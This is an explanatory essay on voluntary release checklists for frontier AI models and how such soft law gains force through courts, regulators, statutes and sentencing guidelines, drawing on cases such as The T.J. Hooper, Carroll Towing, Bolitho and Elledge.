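# Soft-law checklists for testing and release of frontier AI models

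## What a release checklist is and how it can bind without a treaty

A release checklist is a list of steps a company should complete before it puts a new artificial intelligence (AI) model into use. Since 2023, governments, industry groups and AI companies have written such lists for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The early lists were voluntary, but a voluntary list can still bind a company in practice because judges, regulators, customers and insurers can hold the company to it for their own reasons.

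Take a developer (the company that trains a model and decides on its release) that has just finished training a frontier model. It wants to sell access through an API, an interface over which customers send requests while the model itself stays on the developer's machines. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which a coalition of technology companies, research groups and charities first released in 2023, contains a checklist for this case. Together with other lists of the period, it gives the developer roughly six things to do before the launch:

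1. Test what the model can do, above all whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems.
2. Test the safeguards by having people try to get past them, a practice that testers call red teaming.
3. Give outside testers access to the model, with enough time and computing power to find something.
4. Protect the model from theft, which includes staging break-ins against the company's own systems.
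5. Have a named person or board approve the release, and keep a record of the reasons.
6. Publish a report on the tests, their results and the model's known limits.

The whole checklist can be called pre-deployment diligence. Of the six steps in Partnership on AI's version, approval is the least specific. The coalition asks for structures such as independent safety boards, which should define when a model should not be released, but it does not specify who signs off on a release.

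### Terms

Soft law is a published statement of expected conduct that is not itself legally binding. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) lists private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes among its forms. Marchant expected most AI governance to rely on soft law for some time, because the technology moves faster than government rulemaking. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses “hard law” to cover the statutes that legislatures pass and the regulations that the executive branch adopts.

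A checklist is a list of separate steps, each of which an outsider can verify as done or not done. Much soft law does not meet this definition. "Publish your test results" can be a checklist item, but a request to give outside testers "sufficient" access can be one only after someone has defined how much access is sufficient.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. A system card is a document the developer publishes with a particular model to report that model's tests and safeguards. An outsider can use the two to compare what the company promised in general with what it did for that model.

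Outside evaluators and auditors also do different jobs. Evaluators test a model or its safeguards, while auditors check a company's conduct and claims against stated criteria and may not examine the model at all. Auditing was less mature than evaluation when Partnership on AI wrote its checklist, which describes robust third-party auditing as an open challenge.

### Three early lists

The UK government published its list on 27 October 2023, five days before it opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) has nine entries:

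- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what test results would trigger what safeguards
- model evaluations and red teaming
- reporting and information sharing
- security, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
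- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- controls and audits of training data

Officials described all this as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and told readers not to treat it as policy that anyone had to carry out. But they wanted risk thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, which is very nearly the definition of a checklist item.

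Six of the nine entries repeated promises that leading companies had made in July 2023. In Seoul the following year, companies made commitments covering those six and capability scaling. They made no separate commitment on misuse monitoring or training-data audits, the two entries the government had added itself.

Four large developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the institute could request access but not require it.

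Partnership on AI, by contrast, varies its list by type of model and release. On its website, a developer picks one of three model types (specialised, general-purpose or frontier) and one of four release types (open access, restricted access through an API, closed development or research release). The site then shows the matching guidelines, divided into "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. A developer who publishes the weights of a music-generation model gets a shorter list, with no separate item on external evaluation. The developer of a frontier model behind an API gets that item and several others, including a "pre-systems card" that sets out the planned tests before research begins. Developers return to the list when they make a major update to an existing model. After a round of public comment, the coalition extended the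 guidance to companies that adapt, host or build on other people's models, and offered it as input to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Sixteen companies signed the third list, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered commitments. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. The remaining commitments concern investment in better methods, internal responsibilities, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The only hard deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework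 by the next summit, in France.

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to the current version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a running comparison by a research organisation that helped to invent the format. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, two of which, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, were not among the twelve. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead of publishing a framework, and that Samsung published a framework for on-device AI. The signatories had promised to set conditions for halting deployment, but METR found them in only nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had none.

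Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would reach 51%, so part of the shortfall comes from companies' choices rather than immature science. The criteria reflect SaferAI's own preferred framework, the scoring involves judgement, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. This finding is harder to dismiss than the scores,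 since anyone can check it against the documents. An outsider has no way to catch a company breaking a promise worded like that.

### Four routes from a voluntary list to a real cost

Marchant had already described most of the ways in which a non-binding list acquires force in 2019, before any of these three lists existed.

A court may treat the list as evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence case, the court has to decide what conduct it expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position, known as the standard of care, and a published list gives it a starting point. Marchant pointed to the standards of the IEEE, a large engineering society, which was then drafting one on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. If a warehouse robot injured a worker and its maker had never followed that standard, the worker's lawyer could present the standard in court, and the maker's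 departure from it might count as evidence of carelessness even though the standard was voluntary. Marchant argued this in general terms and cited no decided case about AI.

A checklist can also bind a company that publicly promises to follow it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertises that outside evaluators test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested, the FTC can act on the false statement even if no law requires outside testing. This works only against companies that promised something definite. If a developer said only that it "may consider" outside testing, the FTC has little to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will see that vague wording is safer to publish.

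Legislators can make a checklist binding by referring to it in a statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. Each company still chooses most of the content, but breaking its framework can now cost it up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and that vague frameworks make this even less clear. Lawmakers can also refer to a list without creating any duty. In 2018 California adopted a resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that researchers had agreed on at a conference the year before.

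The last route needs no public authority, because customers, insurers, investors and auditors can make the list a condition of doing business. Marchant reports that some insurers required nanotechnology companies to have a risk management programme before covering their liability. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where the leading journals accept papers only from scientists who can show that they follow agreed research standards. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues for using government purchasing to spread such standards. Once a buyer has copied the list into a contract, the seller is legally bound to follow it.

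One route can lead to another. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the large American developers did so. By the end of September 2025, California had a statute with fines for companies that violate their frameworks. Some of the companies had frameworks before Seoul, though, and might well have kept them without the promise they made there.

### What a treaty would add

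Each state that consents to a treaty owes the other parties compliance, and usually has to pass domestic law that binds its own companies. None of the four routes creates such obligations between states. A Californian fine or an FTC complaint matters less to a developer without customers or assets in the United States, and no government can use either to enforce another government's commitments. Bowman (2021) points out that AI applications cross borders easily, which limits how far national legislation can be enforced. Bowman proposed international coordination within a flexible framework, with a choice of instruments from hard law to several forms of soft law.

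Treaties take a long time to come into effect. Governments have to negotiate a text, sign it, and ratify it at home, and a treaty normally takes effect only after a set number have ratified it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a slow example, was negotiated from 1973 to 1982 and entered into force in 1994. UK officials expected their 2023 list to need regular updating, and a treaty with the same level of detail about tests would probably be out of date before its parties had ratified it.

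Soft law can cross borders much faster than a treaty. The first sixteen signatories in Seoul included companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. But each company consented only for itself, and the text lets a signatory change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. A state leaving a treaty would have to do so formally and in front of the other parties.

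### How many programmes have any enforcement behind them

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University searched worldwide for soft-law programmes on AI and found 634 published between 2001 and 2019, as they summarise in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Roughly 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 or later. Public bodies created 36% of them. About 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

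That 30% is a generous figure, because it could include programmes that nobody outside the organisation can check. *Soft law 2.0*, a longer account of the same database, counts mechanisms that depend on the organisation's own resources, such as staff training, a budget line or an internal "champion", as well as those that depend on outsiders, such as third-party verification. The types of programme also suggest that the figure is generous. Of the 634 programmes, about 79% were statements of principles or else recommendations and strategies, about 9% were standards, and only 16 programmes were certification or similar voluntary programmes.

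The search stopped at the end of 2019, so it leaves out every list for frontier models, and the 30% is not a current figure. Gutierrez and Marchant also recorded only what was written in the programmes themselves. If a judge later took one of the other 70% as evidence of what a careful company does, the count would not reflect that.

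## How courts use voluntary guidelines to judge reasonable care

Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Under the usual test, as stated in the South Carolina Supreme Court's *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), the hospital would have to prove duty, breach, and damage caused by the breach. It would need to show that developers owe a duty of care to strangers whom their models might harm, that this developer breached that duty through a careless act or omission in testing or guarding its model, and that better testing or safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

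A release checklist matters most when a court is deciding whether a company was careless, because the court needs evidence of the standard of care. That evidence can include custom, meaning what companies in the trade normally do, and guidelines, which set out what a public or private body thinks companies ought to do. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness by itself (negligence per se), but departing from custom or guidelines does not have that effect. A plaintiff can only offer a voluntary checklist as evidence, usually through an expert witness, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

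### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for New York and New England, each pulling three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and one barge from each tow sank. Four other tugs had set out the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater before the storm. Three of their captains testified they had received weather forecasts by radio. The Hooper's radio was practically useless, and the Montrose had a homemade set that did not work well. No statute required tugs of this type to carry a radio.

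In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), Judge Coxe held the tug owner liable. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that their use was almost universal. On this reading, the owner had fallen below the custom of its trade.

The appeal court upheld the result in 1932 but read the evidence differently. According to the extracts in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand noted that many of the radios belonged to the crews and that only one company equipped its tugs itself. Among owners he found "no custom at all". This was enough to decide the case, since some people had thought the device necessary, and Hand was willing to say that they were right and the others too slack. Lawyers remember the case for his broader point that common practice is usually reasonable, but a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. Hand wrote that courts "must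 in the end say what is required", and that some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse their absence by showing that everyone else omits them.

Later accounts tend to simplify the case. Neither judge found that going without a radio was common practice, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on liability for frontier AI, describes it as common and states that the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Hand did mention that an adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable. He did not need his broader point to decide the case, but American courts have since treated it as the general rule.

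A plaintiff can already use Hand's narrower point against an AI developer. In METR's comparison, three of the twelve companies' safety frameworks set no conditions for halting deployment. A plaintiff suing one of those three could argue, as Hand did about the tugs, that the other nine were right. The company could reply that a written condition is weaker evidence than a radio on a boat, because nobody knows whether the nine would actually halt. Hand's broader point would apply if the plaintiff complained about the lack of a precaution that no developer takes yet.

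### Burden, probability and loss

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand offered a method for telling which precautions a court should require, which he had not done in 1932. In January 1944 the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug readjusted her lines badly, all six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the Anna C. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because her attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

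Hand wrote that no general rule could determine whether a barge owner was careless. The answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take those precautions is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

He put no figures into the formula and introduced the algebra only as a possible way to make the idea clearer. An accident was fairly likely because the harbour was crowded and hurried in wartime, but an attendant who lives on a barge has to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse. It left open whether custom should decide the matter at night. The owner could still recover in full for the collision damage, but had to bear a third of the damage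 from the sinking.

The same comparison applies to delaying a model release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can release a model now or wait two weeks while outside testers try to get past its safeguards against hacking. Waiting would cost $15 million in fees and lost profit. If criminals found a serious flaw first, they would do $1 billion of damage to other people.

| Chance of a serious flaw that criminals would use | Share of such flaws the testers would find | Expected damage the delay prevents | Is releasing now careless? |
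|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | all | $20 million | yes |
| 2% | half | $10 million | no |
| 4% | half | $20 million | yes |
| 0.5% | all | $5 million | no |

The simple form of Hand's formula covers the first and last rows, where the precaution always works. The middle rows add a correction for imperfect testing, which matters a great deal for AI because testers miss flaws. The developer should wait if the chance of a flaw is above 1.5% when testers find every flaw, but only if it is above 3% when they find half.

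Nobody can measure these chances well for a new model, whereas people who worked in New York Harbor had seen barges break loose before. The hospital's expert might estimate a 5% chance of a serious flaw and the developer's expert 0.1%, so even if testers would catch every flaw, the expected damage is either $50 million or $1 million. This uncertainty is a good reason for a court to welcome a checklist. If the list includes two weeks of outside testing, the jury can ask whether the developer did it instead of choosing between the experts' percentages. The list in effect reflects a comparison of the burden of testing with the expected damage for a typical model, though probably one made without numbers.

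However, the model in a lawsuit may not be typical. Hand pointed out that an unattended barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens. Similarly, a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor raises both the probability of harm (P) and its severity (L), so a delay that was excessive for the old model may be the least a careful company would do for the new one.

### How far English courts trust the experts

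English courts have given professional opinion more authority, at least in medicine. In *Bolam* (1957), a doctor gave a psychiatric patient electroconvulsive therapy without restraining him, and the patient suffered fractures. Restraints might have helped, but people in the field generally believed that they could sometimes make fractures more likely, according to *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical men accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor can win even if many other doctors would have acted differently.

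The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, qualified this in *Bolitho* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old boy, had severe breathing trouble in hospital, and the doctor responsible did not come. She said that if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, the treatment that might have saved him. The boy's lawyers wanted the court, not the doctors, to set the standard. The Lords agreed in part. They held that a court does not have to clear a doctor merely because several experts support her, according to teaching notes from PolyU, a Hong Kong university. The judge may be unconvinced that the experts' opinion is "reasonable or responsible", in the words quoted by isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected experts to fail this test only rarely, and they passed it in Patrick's case. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence*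 notes that the doctor won at the trial and in both appeals.

An English court hearing a case about a frontier model would first have to decide whether AI developers have anything like a responsible body of professional opinion. Doctors have licences, long training and thousands of colleagues who do not work for the defendant, but many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for a handful of developers or depend on them for access. If a court accepted their opinion under *Bolam*, a developer that had followed a checklist they approved of would have a very strong defence. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could still ask whether the checklist made sense, for example if it required tests for help with biological weapons but left out hacking without explanation.

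### The playground guidelines

The South Carolina case began in December 1994, when nine-year-old Ginger Sierra slipped while walking across a low set of metal monkey bars at Irmo Elementary School after light rain. Her right leg caught between the bars and broke, damaging the growth plate in her thighbone. Doctors later removed the growth plates in both legs so that her legs would not grow unevenly.

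The school had changed the bars three years earlier. They originally stood above a bench, where children lay and pulled themselves along by their hands. When the principal noticed children climbing on top, he asked a playground-equipment salesman for safety recommendations. The salesman, who was not trained as an engineer, removed the bench and lowered the bars. This left something like a sloping ladder about two feet off the ground, which children walked across with nothing to hold on to.

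Two voluntary documents covered public playgrounds at the time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, had first published its guidelines in 1981, and the American Society for Testing and Materials, a private standards body, had a standard for playground equipment. The family's expert, Steven Bernheim, was prepared to testify that the altered bars lacked handrails and grit on the walking surface, and so did not comply with the national guidelines. The trial judge kept both documents from the jury because they did not bind the school district and the district had not adopted them. The jury found for the district.

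In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), Chief Judge Hearn wrote the opinion that overturned the verdict. Hearn thought the trial judge had confused two uses of a safety list. The family might need to prove that the district had adopted the guidelines if they wanted to show negligence per se, but not if they only wanted to show what a careful school would have done. In 2002 the South Carolina Supreme Court agreed, with one judge dissenting, so the family was entitled to a new trial at which a jury could hear about the guidelines.

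The court said the family could use the guidelines as evidence of the safety practices that generally prevailed in the industry, and as support for its expert, Bernheim. His opinion would be more convincing if the jury knew that a federal agency and a standards body had reached similar conclusions. But the guidelines did not have "the force of law", and the family still had to prove that the altered bars fell short and that this had caused the injury. The decisions Hearn collected from other states set the same limit. New York's highest court, for instance, had said that a jury could treat national standards as some evidence of negligence, but that the trial judge should have told the jury they were not conclusive.

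To get the guidelines admitted, Bernheim only had to say that they were in effect when Ginger fell and that they applied to anyone who ran a public playground, including a school district. The district objected that schools did not generally follow them for existing equipment. The South Carolina Supreme Court replied that the district's failure to use the guidelines did not settle whether it should have. It also cited a Pennsylvania case about trampolines, in which a jury had properly heard about safety standards even though the defendants did not know the standards existed.

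Justice Moore, who dissented, thought nobody had shown that the guidelines applied to equipment already in place. A judge can exclude guidelines that don't cover the item at issue. In another case from Pennsylvania, a judge had excluded a building code because the city exempted existing buildings when it adopted the code, and the school was older than the code. A developer could make the same argument about a model it had released before a checklist came out. But the district in *Elledge* required all its new equipment to meet the guidelines, and the majority saw no good reason for it to ignore them for the old equipment. Similarly, a developer that runs every new model through a checklist would struggle to explain why it kept selling an older model it had never checked.

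Once a jury hears about a checklist, the weight of that evidence depends partly on how many people follow the checklist. NRPA's *Certified Playground Safety Inspector Accident Review*, published by an American parks association, says the playground guidelines can be authoritative evidence to the extent that most reasonable people have adopted them. On this view, a checklist that only two AI developers follow would be weaker evidence than one they all follow, even if both were admissible. The MASC, which advises South Carolina's towns, now cites *Elledge* to warn them that ignoring the playground documents can be costly, and gives them its own checklist.

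### When following the list is not enough

A developer that has followed a respected list can show the jury that others in the field thought its precautions sufficient. Following the list can also help the developer against a claim for punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data and AI policy think tank, Fryc reports that American courts have looked favourably on companies that followed industry standards. He lists three exceptions, in which the company resisted safer designs for economic reasons, failed to warn people of a remaining risk it knew about, or knowingly endangered them.

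A court may give more weight to what a company knew or chose to do than to its compliance with a standard. A standard covers a whole class of products, so it often cannot account for what a company learns about its own. If a developer's testers report that a model gives real help with break-ins, the developer has completed the testing step, but the report also shows that it knew about the danger. Releasing the model without a fix would then look worse than if the developer had honestly overlooked the problem. Some states now promise a legal defence to companies that follow a named framework, but in ordinary negligence law a completed checklist is only part of the evidence.

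A checklist can also hurt a defendant. The plaintiff's expert can cite it instead of relying on personal opinion, and a company that uses it for some of its work can hardly claim not to have known about it. The school district's purchasing rules, presumably written to keep children safe, became evidence against it in this way. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should test less or keep fewer written records.

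Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce liability. They cite a study of nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. The study found that thoroughly documenting a company's governance could significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. This is compatible with Fryc's exceptions if liability depends on whether the company acted on what it found. Refusing to test also carries legal risk, because once a published list includes a test, a plaintiff can point out that the company didn't run it.

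### The claim about the NIST framework

The best-known American candidate for such a list is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published for voluntary use in 2023. The evidence in Fryc's 2026 analysis does not support the claim in its summary that courts are "already using" frameworks like this one to define the standard of care, even where no statute requires it.

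Later, he says only that courts "can" use such frameworks. On the standard of care, he cites the appeal court's decision in *Elledge* and a 2012 ruling in a suit against the cruise company Royal Caribbean, in which a federal court in Florida treated advisory guidelines as admissible but not conclusive. Neither case involved AI. He cites one lawsuit about a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but as an example of plaintiffs arguing that an AI system is a defective product. He cites no judgment in which a court measured a company's conduct against the NIST framework.

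Kierans and colleagues make a similar jump. They say that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force", but in the next sentence they describe the NIST framework's legal weight as "potential". Their example from American case law is the 1932 tug decision. The older cases suggest that an American court would probably let a jury hear about the framework if an expert testified that it applied to the defendant. I think that prediction is fairly safe, but I wouldn't say the same of predictions about anything beyond admissibility.

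Admitting the NIST framework as evidence would not settle much, because it is far less specific than the playground guidelines, which Bernheim could use to point to missing handrails. The framework tells organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but lets them choose the tests and thresholds. An expert would have to explain what it required of a particular developer before a particular release, and the other side's expert could disagree. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to include detailed templates and written reasons for decisions that trade one risk against another, which would give a jury more to check.

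### Two chatbot lawsuits

Families who sue chatbot companies have relied heavily on product liability as well as negligence. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts have not settled whether AI systems count as products, although Fryc thinks AI systems most likely will. Most states also let the parties in product liability cases use industry standards to argue about whether a design was defective or a warning adequate, but a minority do not.

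In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs an app for conversations with fictional chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's account is true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

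*Raine v. OpenAI* bears more directly on testing before release. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its model GPT-4o into a single week to launch before a competing Google product. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

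If a jury heard the case, the date of each list would matter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Under the approach in *Elledge*, the family would have trouble using those commitments to judge the launch itself. The NIST framework, Partnership on AI's checklist and the UK government's list all dated from 2023, so an expert could at least try to rely on them. The family could also argue that the Seoul commitments applied to OpenAI's decision to keep offering the model afterwards.

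### Causation, foresight and settlements

Causation was unusually easy to prove in the tug case. Coxe records that the captain of the Montrose admitted he would certainly have gone into the breakwater if he had received the forecasts, and that the captain of the Hooper said he quite likely would have. A plaintiff who complains about skipped safety tests has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have changed or delayed the model, and that this would have prevented the harm, and the developer can dispute each step.

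*Bolitho* partly answers the second of these arguments. The doctor said that she would not have used the tube even if she had come, but the court still asked whether leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. By the same reasoning, a developer that said it would have released the model whatever the tests showed would also have to defend that release as reasonable. American courts do not have to follow this English decision.

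Causation is further complicated because a criminal or a careless customer often contributes to the harm. A court can divide the loss, as in *Carroll Towing*, where the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each bore a third of the damage from the sinking. All three had merely been careless, though. A developer has a stronger argument that the harm was not its fault when a stranger deliberately commits a crime.

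Developers can also argue that they could not have foreseen what their system would do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. Krook writes about AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and about criminal law, where prosecutors often have to prove intent. Negligence does not require intent. In *Carroll Towing* the Second Circuit found it enough that careless work was reasonable to expect in such a busy harbour, whether or not the barge's owner could have predicted the particular mistake with the lines. Developers can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a danger if a published checklist includes a test for it. That argument is much stronger when the danger is on no list.

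Even a good case takes years. The South Carolina Supreme Court ruled almost eight years after Ginger's fall, and the tug owner's appeal ended four years after the storm. Developers replace frontier models much faster, so a judgment may concern a model no longer sold and tests no longer considered adequate.

Settlements slow the development of the law further. A family may have good reasons to accept one, and a company that settles avoids both a public trial and a ruling that other plaintiffs could use. The cases that reach judgment may be unrepresentative, because companies have the most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong. A settlement could require a company to test its models more thoroughly, but if the terms are confidential, other developers cannot use them as guidance.

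## The United States sentencing list for compliance programmes and the duties of directors

In *Elledge*, the court relied on guidelines that a federal agency and a private standards body had written. Federal courts also use guidelines from the United States Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch. Judges consult them when sentencing offenders, and since 1 November 1991 one chapter has covered convicted organisations. Under that chapter, a company can get a lower fine if it already had an effective compliance programme, meaning internal rules, training and checks against crime by its own staff. Most companies have no legal duty to run such a programme.

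The 1991 list developed over several years, not in response to a single scandal. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's own thirty-year review, begins its account with a Senate report from the 1980s that criticised fines for white-collar crime as small enough to write off as a cost of doing business. The Commission first considered basing fines only on blame or harm. The idea of giving companies credit for trying to prevent crime came up at its hearings in the late 1980s.

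Particular corporate failures had more influence on the 2004 revision. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which told the Commission to make sure its guidelines were tough enough to deter corporate crime. An advisory group was already reviewing the list by then. The Commission moved the criteria out of its commentary and into a separate guideline, section 8B2.1, and strengthened them. The company has to take reasonable steps to do seven things:

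1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. Have the board oversee the programme, make senior executives responsible for it, and give the people who run it day to day adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. Keep people with a known history of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. Train directors, executives and employees.
5. Monitor and audit compliance, evaluate the programme periodically, and let staff report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
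6. Reward compliance and punish violations consistently.
7. Respond to any crime it detects, and change the programme if necessary to prevent another.

The company also has to assess its risk of crime periodically and adjust all seven items on the list to the results. Only parts of the list are a checklist in the strict sense. An outsider can verify that a reporting hotline exists or that directors attended training, but people can disagree about what counts as "adequate resources". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance* (1998), an older version of the list, already made clear that a crime doesn't by itself prove that the programme was ineffective.

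### What the credit is worth

A judge starts with a base fine, which is normally the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and a figure from a table of offences. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The score rises if, for example, managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation. It falls by 3 points for an effective compliance programme, and by up to 5 for reporting the crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility. Each score has two multipliers, and the judge multiplies the base fine by them to get the bottom and top of the range for the fine.

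With a base fine of $10 million, the ranges are:

| Culpability score | Multipliers | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $16 million to $32 million |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

A company with 5 points drops to 2 if it gets the credit for a compliance programme, which cuts both ends of the fine range by 60%. A company with 8 points drops to 5, which cuts them by 37.5%. But a company with 5 points can get down to 0 without any compliance programme if it reports the crime before the government investigates, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.

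A company can also lose the credit, for instance by waiting too long to report a crime it has discovered. Originally, a company lost the credit automatically if senior managers were involved in the crime. Since 2010, a company of any size can still qualify in such cases if it meets several conditions, including having compliance staff who report directly to the board.

### Eleven organisations in thirty years

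Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 of them received the credit. That comparison is slightly unfair because judges applied the fine guidelines to only 2,421 of the organisations, about one in 220 of which received the credit. The guidelines do not cover environmental crimes or most food and drug crimes, and a judge can skip the fine calculation if the company can't pay.

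So judges have almost never given the reward that the Commission offered. The reward may still be worth something, because a company with a good programme may persuade prosecutors not to charge it, and it then never appears in the sentencing figures. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of a programme may contribute to prosecution, since 89.6% of the sentenced organisations had none. That figure can't support the suggestion without a comparable one for companies that weren't prosecuted. About 70% of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms are less likely to have a formal programme anyway. In fiscal year 2021, however, 58% of sentenced organisations reported having one.

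Courts can make the list compulsory for a convicted organisation. Since fiscal year 2000, they have ordered about a fifth of sentenced organisations to set up an effective compliance programme.

Federal agencies also copied the list. The Environmental Protection Agency adapted it in 1995 for its policy on companies that report their own violations, and health regulators began using it as a model for the care industry in 1998. A rule that several agencies proposed in 2007 requires federal contractors to adopt codes of business ethics.

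### How the list reached directors

In 1996 a Delaware judge brought the sentencing list into company law. Delaware matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) are incorporated there.

Employees of Caremark, a health-care company, had allegedly broken federal and state laws, which led to a four-year government investigation. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any money recovered. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, but in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) he also considered what directors must do to prevent crimes they don't know about. Allen thought any rational director acting in good faith would take the sentencing guidelines into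 account, because they gave companies a strong financial reason to have a compliance programme. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to give their company an adequate information and reporting system.

*Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways shareholders can use this duty. They can argue that the directors never set up a reasonable reporting system, or that the directors set one up and then consciously ignored it or the warnings it produced. Both arguments require bad faith, so carelessness, which is enough in a negligence case, is not enough here. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

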